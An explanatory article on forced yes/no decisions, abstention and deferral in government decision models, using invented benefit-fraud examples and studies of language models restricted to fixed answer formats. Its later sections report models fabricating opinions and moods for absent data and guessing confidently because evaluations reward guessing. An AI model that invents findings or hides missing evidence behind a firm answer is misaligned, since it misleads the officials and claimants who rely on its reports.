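# Forced yes/no decisions and the option to abstain in government decision models

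## What are binary classification, abstention and deferral?

ProPublica reported that in 2025 a language model reviewing contracts for the US Department of Veterans Affairs judged one contract cancelable even though it had labeled every field "not found". This is a forced decision, a yes or no that a system gives because it can't return anything else. Public bodies use many models that can give only two answers, such as eligible or ineligible, or fraud or no fraud. Other models can also abstain, which means they return no decision on a case. A model defers when it abstains and passes the case to a person to decide.

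Selective prediction is the study of models that may abstain. Researchers also call it selective classification, or classification with a reject option. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) count papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970 among the earliest work.

### From a file to a yes or a no

A binary classifier is a model that assigns every case to one of two classes. It starts from features, the recorded facts about a case. For a benefit claim these might be the earnings that the claimant declared, the earnings that an employer reported, the rent and the number of children. From the features the model computes a score between 0 and 1. Ideally the score is the probability that the case is positive (here, that the office is paying the claimant too much), given what is on file:

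$$r(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x)$$

where *X* stands for the features and *Y* for the truth. The last step compares the score with a threshold, the score at which the answer changes from no to yes. The part of the model that turns out the final answer is its output head, and a binary output head can express only the two classes. In a language model, an answer format that allows only yes or no does the same job.

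Most models learn to assign scores from past cases with known outcomes, but a score can also come from a formula that a person wrote. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the body mass index as an example. With a cutoff of 30, the index becomes a classifier for the risk of diabetes, but it isn't very accurate.

The same chapter points out that the unknown outcome may lie in the future (will this applicant repay the loan?) or may already be a fact that nobody has checked. Many administrative decisions are of the second kind. A claimant either is or isn't entitled to this month's payment, and an official could usually find out with enough effort. So the office often has the option of gathering more evidence.

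### A thousand benefit claims

The base rate is the share of positive cases in the whole population. The Canary (2026) reported an official figure of 21 overpaid claimants in every 100 for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, in the financial year ending in 2026. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimated this figure from a sample of claims. Its annual statistics, *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), cover honest mistakes as well as fraud. The table uses this base rate, so 210 of its 1,000 claims are overpaid, but its scores are invented.

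| Score | Claims | Overpaid | Answer at threshold 0.5 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 720 | 36 | not overpaid | 36 |
| 0.40 | 120 | 48 | not overpaid | 48 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 36 | overpaid | 24 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | overpaid | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 210 | | 118 |

A false positive is a yes when the correct answer is no. Here, the model makes 34 of them by flagging claimants whose payments are correct. A false negative is a no when the correct answer is yes, and the model makes 84. The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the model flags (34 of 790, or about 4%). The false negative rate is the share of overpaid claims that it misses (84 of 210, or 40%).

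Someone who receives an overpayment letter will care about how often the model's flags are wrong. Of the 160 claims that the model flags, 34 are fine, so about one flag in five is wrong. That share depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of all claims that are overpaid. If only 5% of claims were overpaid and both error rates stayed the same, the model would flag 30 claims correctly and about 41 wrongly, so more than half of the letters would go to people who owe nothing.

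Overall accuracy does not show most of this. The model in the table is right on 88% of claims, but a model that labelled every claim "not overpaid" would be right on 79%.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. At 0.7 the model flags only the 100 claims scored 0.90, so false positives fall from 34 to 10 and false negatives rise from 84 to 120. A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest total errors when the scores are true probabilities. *Classification* explains that this threshold is the right choice only if both kinds of error are equally bad. An office that considers a wrongful accusation worse than a missed overpayment should set the threshold higher.

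The invented scores are also calibrated, meaning that they match frequencies. For example, of the 120 claims scored 0.40, 48 are overpaid, which is 40%. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, and it doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every claim a score of 0.21 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the office decide whom to check.

### Leaving some claims undecided

Now suppose the model abstains on the two middle rows, where the scores are 0.40 and 0.60. It decides 820 claims and leaves 180 undecided. Its coverage, the share of cases it decides, is 82%. It makes 46 errors on those 820 claims, so its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it decides, is 5.6%. Without abstention, the error rate was 11.8%.

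Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective classifier as a pair of functions. One of them, *f*, is an ordinary classifier. The other, *g*, equals 1 for the cases that the model should answer and 0 for those where its output is "don't know". Coverage is then the average of *g* over the population, and selective risk is

$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}$$

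where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The numerator counts errors only where the model answered (46 in 1,000), and the denominator is coverage (820 in 1,000).

In this notation, a standard classifier is the special case in which *g* equals 1 everywhere, as El-Yaniv and Wiener note, so its coverage is always 100%. They also note that any classifier can reach zero risk by rejecting every case, which is why a figure for selective risk means little without the coverage. How much coverage must be given up to lower the risk depends on the model and the task. One of Geifman and El-Yaniv's networks, which sorted small photographs into ten classes, was right on about 93.5% of them when it had to answer every time. When it could abstain to keep its error rate on the photographs it answered to 1%, it answered 79% of them.

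Selective risk leaves out the outcomes of cases the model declines. The 180 claims in the middle rows are the hard ones, and the model would get 72 of them (40%) wrong if forced to answer. We can't tell from the 5.6% figure whether a person would do better. Chow's rule assigns a loss to an error and a loss to a referral, and uses them to determine when the model should stop answering. Learning to defer trains the model together with the rule for referring cases to a person, taking into account the errors that person is likely to make.

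### Conflicting evidence, unfamiliar cases and missing inputs

A model can abstain for different reasons, which call for different responses from the office. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, as does *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025).

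Ambiguity rejection means abstaining on cases close to the boundary between the classes, where the evidence points both ways. Of the claims scored 0.40, for example, some are overpaid and some aren't, and the features don't separate them. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe this uncertainty as irreducible because it comes from randomness in the outcome itself. For a benefit claim, it is irreducible only given the features on file, and a call to the employer may resolve it. An official who gets only the same file is left with much the same uncertainty as the model. Deferral helps most when the person can get information that the model could not, and Ruggieri and Pugnana name access to further information, such as extra medical tests, as one advantage of human experts.

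Novelty rejection means abstaining on cases unlike those in the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that withholds its prediction for patients younger than any in its training set. Similarly, a benefits model might abstain when a claimant has a kind of income that appeared in no past claim. The model's score doesn't reliably identify such cases, since an unfamiliar case can score 0.05 or 0.95 as easily as 0.50. Detecting them requires a separate check of how closely the new case resembles the training data.

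Some cases have missing inputs. A blank field can make a case ambiguous, because less evidence tends to leave the score nearer the base rate, and an unusual pattern of blanks can make it novel. Missing inputs still deserve separate treatment because the remedy is simple, such as asking for a payslip. In the veterans' contract example, the model had found nothing about the contract, so it had no grounds for either answer, and the sensible next step was to open the document again. An office that treats blank files the same as conflicting ones will send investigators when a reminder letter would be enough.

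### What the office does with the answer

The harm a forced answer does depends on the model's role. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) classified the automated systems that authorities use in migration and asylum cases, and the distinctions also apply to benefits and procurement. A model may decide a case alone, pick out cases for investigation (which Palmiotto calls "automated suspicion"), or advise an official, for example by producing evidence that the official weighs.

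When the model decides alone, its output is the legal outcome. A forced answer can then be an adverse decision, which is one against the person or body concerned, such as a denial, a termination or a finding of fraud. The decision stands until somebody contests it, and the person it harms has to notice any error. A wrongful approval also harms the state, but few applicants will appeal against one.

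When the model selects cases for investigation, a forced yes opens an inquiry instead of closing the file, but the inquiry itself can do harm. Palmiotto describes a UK Home Office tool, in use since 2019, that sorts couples who plan to marry into green and red. Officials interviewed couples rated high risk and visited their homes, or delayed their weddings by up to seventy days. After a forced no, nobody opens the file, so nobody learns whether the no was right. Abstention is also awkward in this role because doubtful cases already go to investigators. If the model abstains on a claim because the wage data are blank, and the claim gets the same red label as one with forged payslips, the claimant is treated as a suspect because of missing data. The system needs a separate label for "undetermined" cases so that investigators can distinguish them from "suspicious" ones.

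When the model advises, the official can in principle overrule it, but a forced yes/no answer hides how uncertain the result is. A yes at a score of 0.51 looks the same as a yes at 0.99. Some advisory systems avoid this. Germany's migration authority uses software that estimates an asylum seeker's dialect from a recording and puts the percentages in the file, such as 60% Levantine Arabic and 20% Gulf Arabic. Reporting the percentages doesn't address Palmiotto's doubt that dialect recognition is a suitable way to prove fraud at all. Advice can also be the main basis for a decision. In Canada, a tribunal took refugee status away from two sisters with a facial recognition photo comparison as the primary evidence.

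These roles blur in practice, and how officials use a model's output matters more than the model's formal role. The Home Office defended another tool, which graded visa applicants by risk, as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". In the veterans' case, the programmer told ProPublica that he handed staff a list with the cancelable contracts at the top, and both he and the department say that people made the final decisions. But in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

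### Who decides when the model doesn't

El-Yaniv and Wiener see the appeal of selective classification partly in applications that can accept "partial coverage of the domain". A benefits office can't, because it owes every claimant an answer. When the model abstains, the state still has to decide, so the case passes to somebody else. This takes time, and payments may continue or stop while the case waits. If they stop, the abstention can feel to the claimant much like a refusal.

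Some systems are designed to make this transfer. Under the regulation for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorization scheme for visitors who need no visa, the software issues the authorization if its checks produce no hit. If there is a hit, officials in a national unit decide. Norway's immigration directorate similarly automates approvals of certain family residence and citizenship applications and leaves the rest to caseworkers. In both cases, only approvals are automatic, and officials make every refusal. Applicants therefore go through different procedures. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on the EU's rules for automated decisions, raises this complication about processes with several stages, where automation may apply to only some of the people involved.

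Whether deferral reduces errors depends on how accurately officials decide the cases they receive. If they get one in five of the 180 claims wrong, they add 36 errors to the model's 46, for a total of 82, compared with 118 if the model had been forced to answer. If they get two in five wrong, the total is 118 again, and the office has also paid for 180 reviews.

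## Why does a two-outcome classifier decide even when inputs are missing or ambiguous?

A two-outcome classifier decides every case because its arithmetic has no other result. Many such models add up the evidence in a file to get a number *z*, which is higher the more the file points to yes. They then turn *z* into a score with the sigmoid function:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad P(\text{no}) = 1 - P(\text{yes})$$

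A two-outcome classifier's probabilities always sum to one, which leaves no probability for "can't tell". Every file gets a score that falls on one side of the threshold. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, gives the example of a neural network trained to tell cats from dogs, which will return some value even for a picture of a pizza.

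A program can produce a decision even when its calculation fails. In most programming languages, checking whether an undefined score is above the threshold returns false, and the program may record that as a no.

### Conflicting evidence and no evidence

Suppose half of the claims that reach a fraud team are overpaid. A claim with an empty file should score 0.5, because the model has only the base rate to go on. A claim with a bank statement that multiplies the odds of an overpayment by nine and an employer's letter that divides them by nine also scores 0.5. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether a claim needs more documents or someone to weigh the ones already there.

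With a lower base rate, an empty file looks like a fairly confident no. At the 21% rate for Universal Credit, it should score about 0.21, so a rule that abstains on scores near 0.5 would still classify it.

### What software does with a blank field

Most models can't use a blank field. *Imputation of missing values*, a page in the manual for the popular free machine learning library scikit-learn, explains that most of the library's models expect a number in every field. Developers therefore fill in the blanks, which statisticians call imputation. The library's simplest tool for this inserts the field's average, its most common value or a constant. If a field was blank in every training case, the tool drops it or, on request, fills it with a constant, usually zero.

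Once the software has filled the gap, the model treats the invented value like a real one. A developer can prevent this by adding a "missing" flag, an extra field that equals 1 wherever the original was blank. The manual recommends the flag because it tends to improve predictions, but the option is off by default. Tresegnie's code for scikit-learn also creates no flag for a field that had no blanks in the training data, even if blanks turn up later. This could easily happen in an office that trains its model on closed cases, since officials have usually chased up the missing documents by then. A related scikit-learn tool alerts the user by default, stopping with an error when a field is blank for the first time.

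A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as whether declared earnings exceed £800, so it needs a rule for claimants whose earnings were not recorded. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) gives every question a default branch for missing values. During training, the software tries the cases with missing values on both branches and keeps the branch that fits the past cases better.

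If the training data had no blanks, the software cannot learn from it how to handle them. The boosted trees in scikit-learn then send a blank down the branch that most training cases took. So do those in H2O, another machine learning package, according to its manual page *Missing Values*. Developers question this fallback in a GitHub thread, *BUG(?) Missing-values in RandomForest*, and one traces it to a third library, LightGBM. H2O also treats any category that was absent from the training data as a blank, so a claimant with a new type of visa would follow the same path as the majority.

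Blanks and zeros can also get mixed up. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the linear version treats blanks as zeros. When data is in a compressed format that leaves out zeros, the tree version treats zeros as blanks, so a claimant who earned nothing takes the same branch as one whose earnings are unknown.

### A claim with an unknown income

Here is an invented fraud model with two fields:

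$$\text{score} = \sigma(-2.4 + 1.6a + 1.2b)$$

The field *a* is 1 if the claimant's declared income doesn't match the employer's figure, and *b* is 1 if the office has overpaid this claimant before. The threshold is 0.25. For one claimant, *b* = 0, but *a* is unknown because the employer hasn't replied.

If the software codes the blank as 0, the score is 0.08 and the answer is no, but coding it as 1 raises the score to 0.31 and changes the answer to yes. A programmer's choice between the two therefore decides the case, even though the claimant's circumstances are the same either way.

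A better method is to average over the possibilities. If 20% of claimants have a mismatch, the score is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.31 = 0.13, which is a no. (Filling in the average value, *a* = 0.2, gives 0.11 instead, because the sigmoid is curved.) The answer would change only if more than about 74% of such claimants had a mismatch. But among 100 claimants like this one, about 20 do have a mismatch and would have got a yes if the employer had replied, and averaging doesn't help the office find them.

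Claimants whose files are completely blank all get the same verdict, because the software fills every empty file with the same values and the model computes the same score. Filling in zeros gives a score of 0.08 and a no, while filling in ones gives 0.60 and a yes. If the office fills in averages of 0.2 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*, the score is 0.15, which is a no at a threshold of 0.25. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would change the verdict to a yes for all of these claimants, although the office has learned nothing about any of them.

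### Deciding only when the blank can't change the answer

The office could instead work out the lowest and highest scores the blank allows and decide only if both fall on the same side of the threshold.

| *a* (income mismatch) | *b* (earlier overpayment) | Possible scores | Answer at threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 0.08 to 0.23 | no |
| 1 | unknown | 0.31 to 0.60 | yes |
| unknown | 0 | 0.08 to 0.31 | abstain |
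| unknown | 1 | 0.23 to 0.60 | abstain |
| unknown | unknown | 0.08 to 0.60 | abstain |

In this model, a blank in *a* always matters. If the office knows *a*, a blank in *b* makes no difference, so there is no point in writing to anyone about it. A rule that sent every incomplete file to an official would waste time on the top two rows.

Horowitz and Lee (2025) give this kind of interval rule a formal basis in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*. Their model classifies a case by whether a weighted sum of its features is above or below zero. The intervals arise because the data determine the weights only to within a range, not because fields are blank. Two optimization problems find the lowest and highest sums that the data allow for each case. The rule classifies the case if both sums are on the same side of zero and abstains otherwise.

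The argument for the rule assumes that abstaining is worse than a right answer but better than a wrong one. When the interval straddles the cut-off, either answer could be wrong, so abstaining has the least bad worst case. The same argument applies to a blank field. If abstaining is impossible, the 2025 version uses a fair coin toss.

Horowitz and Lee's revised version, dated August 28, 2026, keeps the interval rule but drops the assumption that both errors cost the same. It also judges actions by regret, which is the extra cost compared with the choice of someone who knew the right answer. Abstaining is now the best response to a straddling interval only if its worst-case regret is no larger than the regret of either error. Suppose a wrongful yes has a regret of 10, a wrongful no 3 and a review 4. The office should then answer no to every ambiguous case, because that can cost it at most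 3. If it must decide and can do so by lot, the revised rule replaces the fair coin with

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{\text{regret of a wrongful no}}{\text{regret of a wrongful yes} + \text{regret of a wrongful no}}$$

which here is 3/13, or 23%. This caps the expected regret at about 2.3. It also means that two claimants with identical files can get different answers, which a benefits office would find hard to defend in front of a tribunal.

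Interval rules can leave many cases undecided. Horowitz and Lee applied theirs to 2,880 employer ratings of résumés, which they sorted into 12 groups by grade average and internship. Ordinary logistic regression, which always produces a yes or no, assigned six groups to a callback and six to no callback. The interval rule assigned four groups to each outcome and left four undecided. When Horowitz and Lee treated the grades as known only to within a range, the number of undecided groups rose to six.

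An interval also doesn't reflect how likely each possibility is. If only 1% of claimants had an income mismatch, the range in the example would still run from 0.08 to 0.31 and the rule would still abstain. Averaging accounts for likelihood, but the office needs a reliable estimate of the chance of a mismatch.

### Why the field is blank

The 20% in the example has to come from claimants with complete records. It holds for claimants with blanks only if the blanks occur at random, and they seldom do. According to the scikit-learn manual, discarding incomplete cases generally introduces bias, since the remaining cases are rarely representative of the population. The H2O manual says its trees treat a missing value as "missing for a reason". *Machine Learning for Zombie Hunting* (2023) uses the gaps in companies' accounts to help predict which companies are in distress.

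A missing record looks the same whether the reason for it is associated with overpayment or with bad luck. An employer who doesn't answer the benefits office may be paying staff in cash or may have gone bankrupt, and a claimant without payslips may be hiding a job or may have spent the month in hospital.

A "missing" flag lets the model learn the average effect of all these reasons. Suppose 27% of past claimants with *b* = 0 and no reply from the employer had been overpaid. With the blank coded as 0, training would give the flag a weight of about 1.4, since σ(−2.4 + 1.4) = 0.27. Every such claimant would then score above the threshold and get a yes. The score is accurate for the group, so the flag improves the model by the usual measures. But for any one claimant, the only evidence is that the employer didn't answer a letter. Some real fraud systems have treated missing records as a sign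 of guilt in much the same way.

### Leaving a field blank on purpose

People can also withhold information because they know or guess how the model treats a blank. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues) gives the example of a US college that accepts scores from either of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Each score is high or low, and some applicants have taken only one test. Of those who took only the ACT and scored high, 60% are suitable, so the college would like to accept them. But then applicants with a low SAT and a high ACT, of whom only 30% are suitable, will leave out the SAT, and the college can't tell the two groups apart.

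The best available rule rejects everyone who reports only a high ACT score, including honest applicants who took only the ACT. With the paper's probabilities, the college would judge 75% of applicants correctly if nobody withheld anything. Withholding lowers this to 70% if the college keeps its original rule, and the best available rule raises it to 72.5%.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues then tested ordinary methods on credit data from four countries, where guessing would be right half the time. They deleted 20% of the values at random and let simulated applicants hide any field if that got them approved. The accuracy of logistic regression with filled-in values fell from 67% to 58% on the German data, but only from 80% to 79% on the Australian data. The drop was smaller there because the fill-in values generally counted against the applicant, so hiding a field seldom helped.

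One of their remedies is a set of models that each require certain fields, and an applicant is approved if any one model approves. Supplying another fact can then never turn an approval into a refusal, so applicants gain nothing by hiding one. On the German data, this method reached 64% accuracy whether or not applicants could hide fields. It was slightly less accurate than logistic regression when applicants were honest and clearly more accurate when they hid fields strategically.

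In the benefits example, coding the blank as 0 rewards a claimant who hides a mismatch, because the score drops from 0.31 to 0.08. Coding it as 1 removes the reward but flags everyone who has a genuine gap. Sending blanks to an official doesn't remove the incentive. A claimant who expects the model to flag them may prefer to take a chance with an official, especially if payments continue during the wait. If payments stop, claimants have a strong reason to fill in the form, but those who can't get the document suffer most. The office has more freedom in how it treats blanks when the data come from an employer or another agency, since the claimant can't withhold those data directly.

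### High scores far from the training data

Even when every field is filled in, training may have taught a model nothing useful about an unfamiliar case. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of neural network gives such cases high-confidence scores instead of scores near the middle.

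A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. It divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs change linearly with the input. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the outputs for the two classes keeps growing, and the probability of one class approaches 1.

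The invented fraud model shows the same effect if *a* is replaced by an amount of money. Let *z* = −2.4 + 0.01*d*, where *d* is the gap in pounds between declared and reported income. A gap of £50 scores 0.13. If one employer reports in pence, the same gap is recorded as 5,000, and the score is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. Some databases use 9999 to mean "unknown". If the software doesn't recognise that code, it treats an unknown gap as £9,999, and the model gives a score of practically 1 for an overpayment.

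The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without bound, so it doesn't apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values have a maximum, or to yes/no fields. A decision tree's score stops changing once an amount passes the last cutoff the tree tests, which avoids false certainty but doesn't flag the case as unusual. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older type of network, which compares each case with stored examples, gives every class nearly equal probability far from its data, so classifiers don't have to become more certain as inputs move away from the data.

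Later work has extended the result and found ways around it. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the proof to inputs where only some of the fields are extreme, which is the likelier kind of error in a benefits file. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, which in effect gives the model a third outcome. The output for this class depends on squares, so it outgrows those of the ordinary classes as the input moves away from the data. They also point out that the original theorem does not apply to networks with layer normalization, a step that keeps internal values within bounds. However, a bounded output can still be a very high score. Miani (2026) concludes that larger models and datasets reduce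 overconfidence without removing its cause.

Much of this research is about images, but most government files are tables. De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026) compared models on 112 tabular datasets in *High Performance, Low Reliability*. The newest type, pretrained on many artificial tables, was best at ranking cases. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes how developers of one such model added missing values and outliers to its artificial training tables. To test confidence, De Melo Costa and colleagues had each model give sets of answers that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. At the set size where each model did worst, the new models' sets contained the correct answer about 50% of the time and those of boosted trees about 54%. That gap is small compared with the variation between datasets. It was much wider on 20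 artificial datasets with a lot of noise, where the figures were 61% for the new models and 84% for boosted trees.

### Does it help to keep the score?

When a file is complete but its evidence conflicts, a yes/no output is largely harmless as long as the office keeps the score and uses it later, because the office can still send a middle band of scores to review.

The score is much less useful when inputs are missing, because the software fills in the blanks before it computes the score. In the example, a claimant whose employer confirmed the income scores 0.08. A claimant whose employer never replied also scores 0.08 if the software codes the blank as 0. Nobody who receives the score can tell the two claimants apart, and a review band from 0.40 to 0.60 will catch neither. Unfamiliar cases have the same problem. Hein and colleagues note that neither rescaling the scores nor rejecting low-confidence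 cases will detect inputs far from the training data, because the model assigns those inputs such high confidence.

Some methods report more than a single score. Horowitz and Lee mention Dempster–Shafer theory, which describes a claim with three numbers that sum to one and represent the evidence for it, the evidence against it and what remains unknown. An empty file would be (0, 0, 1) and an evenly conflicting one (0.5, 0.5, 0), whereas a single score could be 0.5 for both. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) adds a set of plausible probabilities to an already trained model. But if the software has replaced a blank with a zero, no later calculation can distinguish it from a real zero, because the model's input is the same in both cases.

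The office therefore needs to keep a list of the blank fields with each score. It can also store the lowest and highest possible scores. For a weighted sum like the one in the example, that takes two extra calculations per claim. If the fields interact, as they can in a more complicated model, ten blank yes/no fields would mean trying up to 1,024 combinations.

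## What do language models do when the answer format has no place for "unknown"?

A language model writes text, so it can reply "the file doesn't say" as easily as "yes". It becomes a binary classifier only when somebody restricts its answer to two options.

### How a format turns a language model into a classifier

The loosest way to restrict a model's answer is to end the prompt with "answer yes or no". Language models sorted veterans' contracts and humanities grants in the United States in 2025 using prompts of this kind. The model can still write something else, but whether that helps depends on how the office's software handles an unexpected reply.

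A required data field is a stricter limit on the answer. Programs that store a model's answers often request JSON, a standard format made of named fields, and supply a schema that lists the fields and the values each may hold. If the schema allows only "yes" or "no" for a field called "overpaid", "unknown" is an error.

Constrained decoding is stricter still. At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The decoding software sets the probability of every token that the schema forbids to zero and rescales the others. For a yes/no field, this leaves

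$$P'(\text{yes}) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Suppose that an unrestricted model would start its reply with "The" or "There" 97% of the time, on the way to a sentence about a missing payslip. It would start with "yes" 2% of the time and "no" 1% of the time. If the software allows only "yes" and "no" and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, "yes" rises to 67%, and software that always takes the likeliest token will record a yes. The rescaled probabilities look like those of an ordinary two-outcome classifier, but they leave out the 97% that the model assigned to a different kind of answer.

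### Describing replies that nobody had seen

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how much the answer format matters when a question has no answer. It used 40 invented social media posts. One had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the model saw only these counts, not the replies themselves. Usman then asked what people thought of the post. Any opinion a model reported was fabricated, because the model had nothing to base it on.

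Each of 13 models answered in three formats. The first was a few sentences of prose. The second was JSON in which every field could be null or "insufficient evidence". The third was JSON with required fields, including a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. The table shows how often the models fabricated.

| Model | Prose | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON with required fields |
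|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight other open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. When it answered in prose, it almost always wrote that it had no replies to base an answer on. It used the "insufficient evidence" option every time that option was available. When the fields were required, it invented a public reaction in all 40 runs.

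The nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mostly ignored the option. But they also fabricated in most of their prose answers, so the format could not increase their fabrication much. Usman's claim that the form causes the fabrication therefore rests largely on GPT-5.5. Haiku fabricated in about half of its prose answers but never when given the required fields, because all 40 times it broke the format and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 runs.

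A program that expects JSON will treat such a refusal as a crash. For a public office, a crash may be better than an invented finding, because someone then has to look at the case. That advantage disappears if the program retries until it gets a valid record, or stores a failed reply as a "no". GPT-5.5 with the "insufficient evidence" option was the only combination that produced neither fabrications nor broken records.

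Usman also ran five of the open-weight models under constrained decoding, with "insufficient evidence" among the permitted values. In about 200 runs, the models never used it for the sentiment and never left the themes or the quote blank. They used it 12 times for a field on how controversial the post was, after filling the rest of the record with made-up content. Usman concludes that the models notice the option and avoid it where using it would mean giving no answer. The 12 uses show that the option was available, but they are weak evidence of why the models avoided it elsewhere, because nine of them came from a single model.

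A second set of inputs was 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 picked a mood for the customer all 20 times, but wrote in the quote field that no quote was available. It could write this warning in the quote field because that field accepted free text, while the mood had to come from a fixed list. Similarly, a model in a benefits system could enter a firm decision in the yes/no field and write in the "reasons" field that the wage records are missing. An office that reads only the yes/no field would miss that warning.

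None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about the tickets in any format. Sonnet had fabricated something for 90% of the posts, so a good result on one kind of record is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. When the tickets did include a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every required field correctly.

Telling models not to infer sentiment was a weak safeguard when the answer format had required fields. The instruction made no difference to four of the six models that Usman tried, including GPT-5.5, although each had only ten runs. In an earlier version of the task, the same instruction cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%.

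One independent researcher, Usman, wrote *PhantomFill*, and most of its percentages come from 40 runs. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.5 are 0–13% in prose and 91–100% with required fields, so chance can't explain that gap. It's less clear how far the results extend beyond invented English-language inputs on two subjects. Usman also ran the commercial models through their makers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions.

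### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, includes a proof.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores 0. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Guessing raises scores especially on yes/no questions. On 100 such questions about which it knows nothing, a model would average 50 points by guessing at random and get none by abstaining.

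Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential evaluations gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use scores from such evaluations to choose training data, methods and the model they release, so they end up selecting for guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that more capable models won't remove the problem entirely, because some questions are unanswerable.

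The old remedy, familiar from school exams, is to take points off for errors. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Call the right-hand side *t*. Solving for the penalty gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A tester who wants answers only above 50% confidence should therefore deduct 1 point for an error. For 75% the penalty is 3 points, and for 90% it is 9. With a penalty of 3, an answer 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. The tester can get the same effect by giving *t* points for abstaining and none for an error.

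The penalty for errors only works if the format allows abstention. In a required yes/no field, a model that is 51% sure the answer is yes should answer yes, whether the penalty is one point or nine.

Kalai and colleagues also think the test should state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. They tried this on four models with 4,326 factual questions. In one condition, each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. With this double-checking, GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42%, so it would look worse on a normal leaderboard. But its scores with a one-point penalty imply that its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. When the question stated how errors would count, all four models scored higher with double-checking at every penalty.

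The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the double-checking, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The proof shows what the scoring rewards, but it can't show how much of a given model's guessing comes from that reward. The best evidence on that question comes from comparing models before and after particular kinds of training.

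### Reasoning training and missing context

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. Some have false premises or no known answer, and others leave out a fact that the answer depends on, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much of a drug to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

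Some of the 20 models were reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even as answers to ordinary questions improved. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects the training focused on. The models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite final answer, sometimes because they had made up the missing fact.

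This fits the argument about scoring, since reasoning training usually rewards a model for right answers that a program can check. Another result in *AbstentionBench* suggests a second cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of open models after each training stage. On questions with missing context, abstention fell most sharply when the model learned from example conversations, before any rewards for right answers. The researchers suspect that the examples contained few incomplete questions. A later stage with rewards for checkable answers reduced abstention further. This pattern is discouraging for public offices, because questions with missing context are the ones that most resemble an incomplete benefit file.

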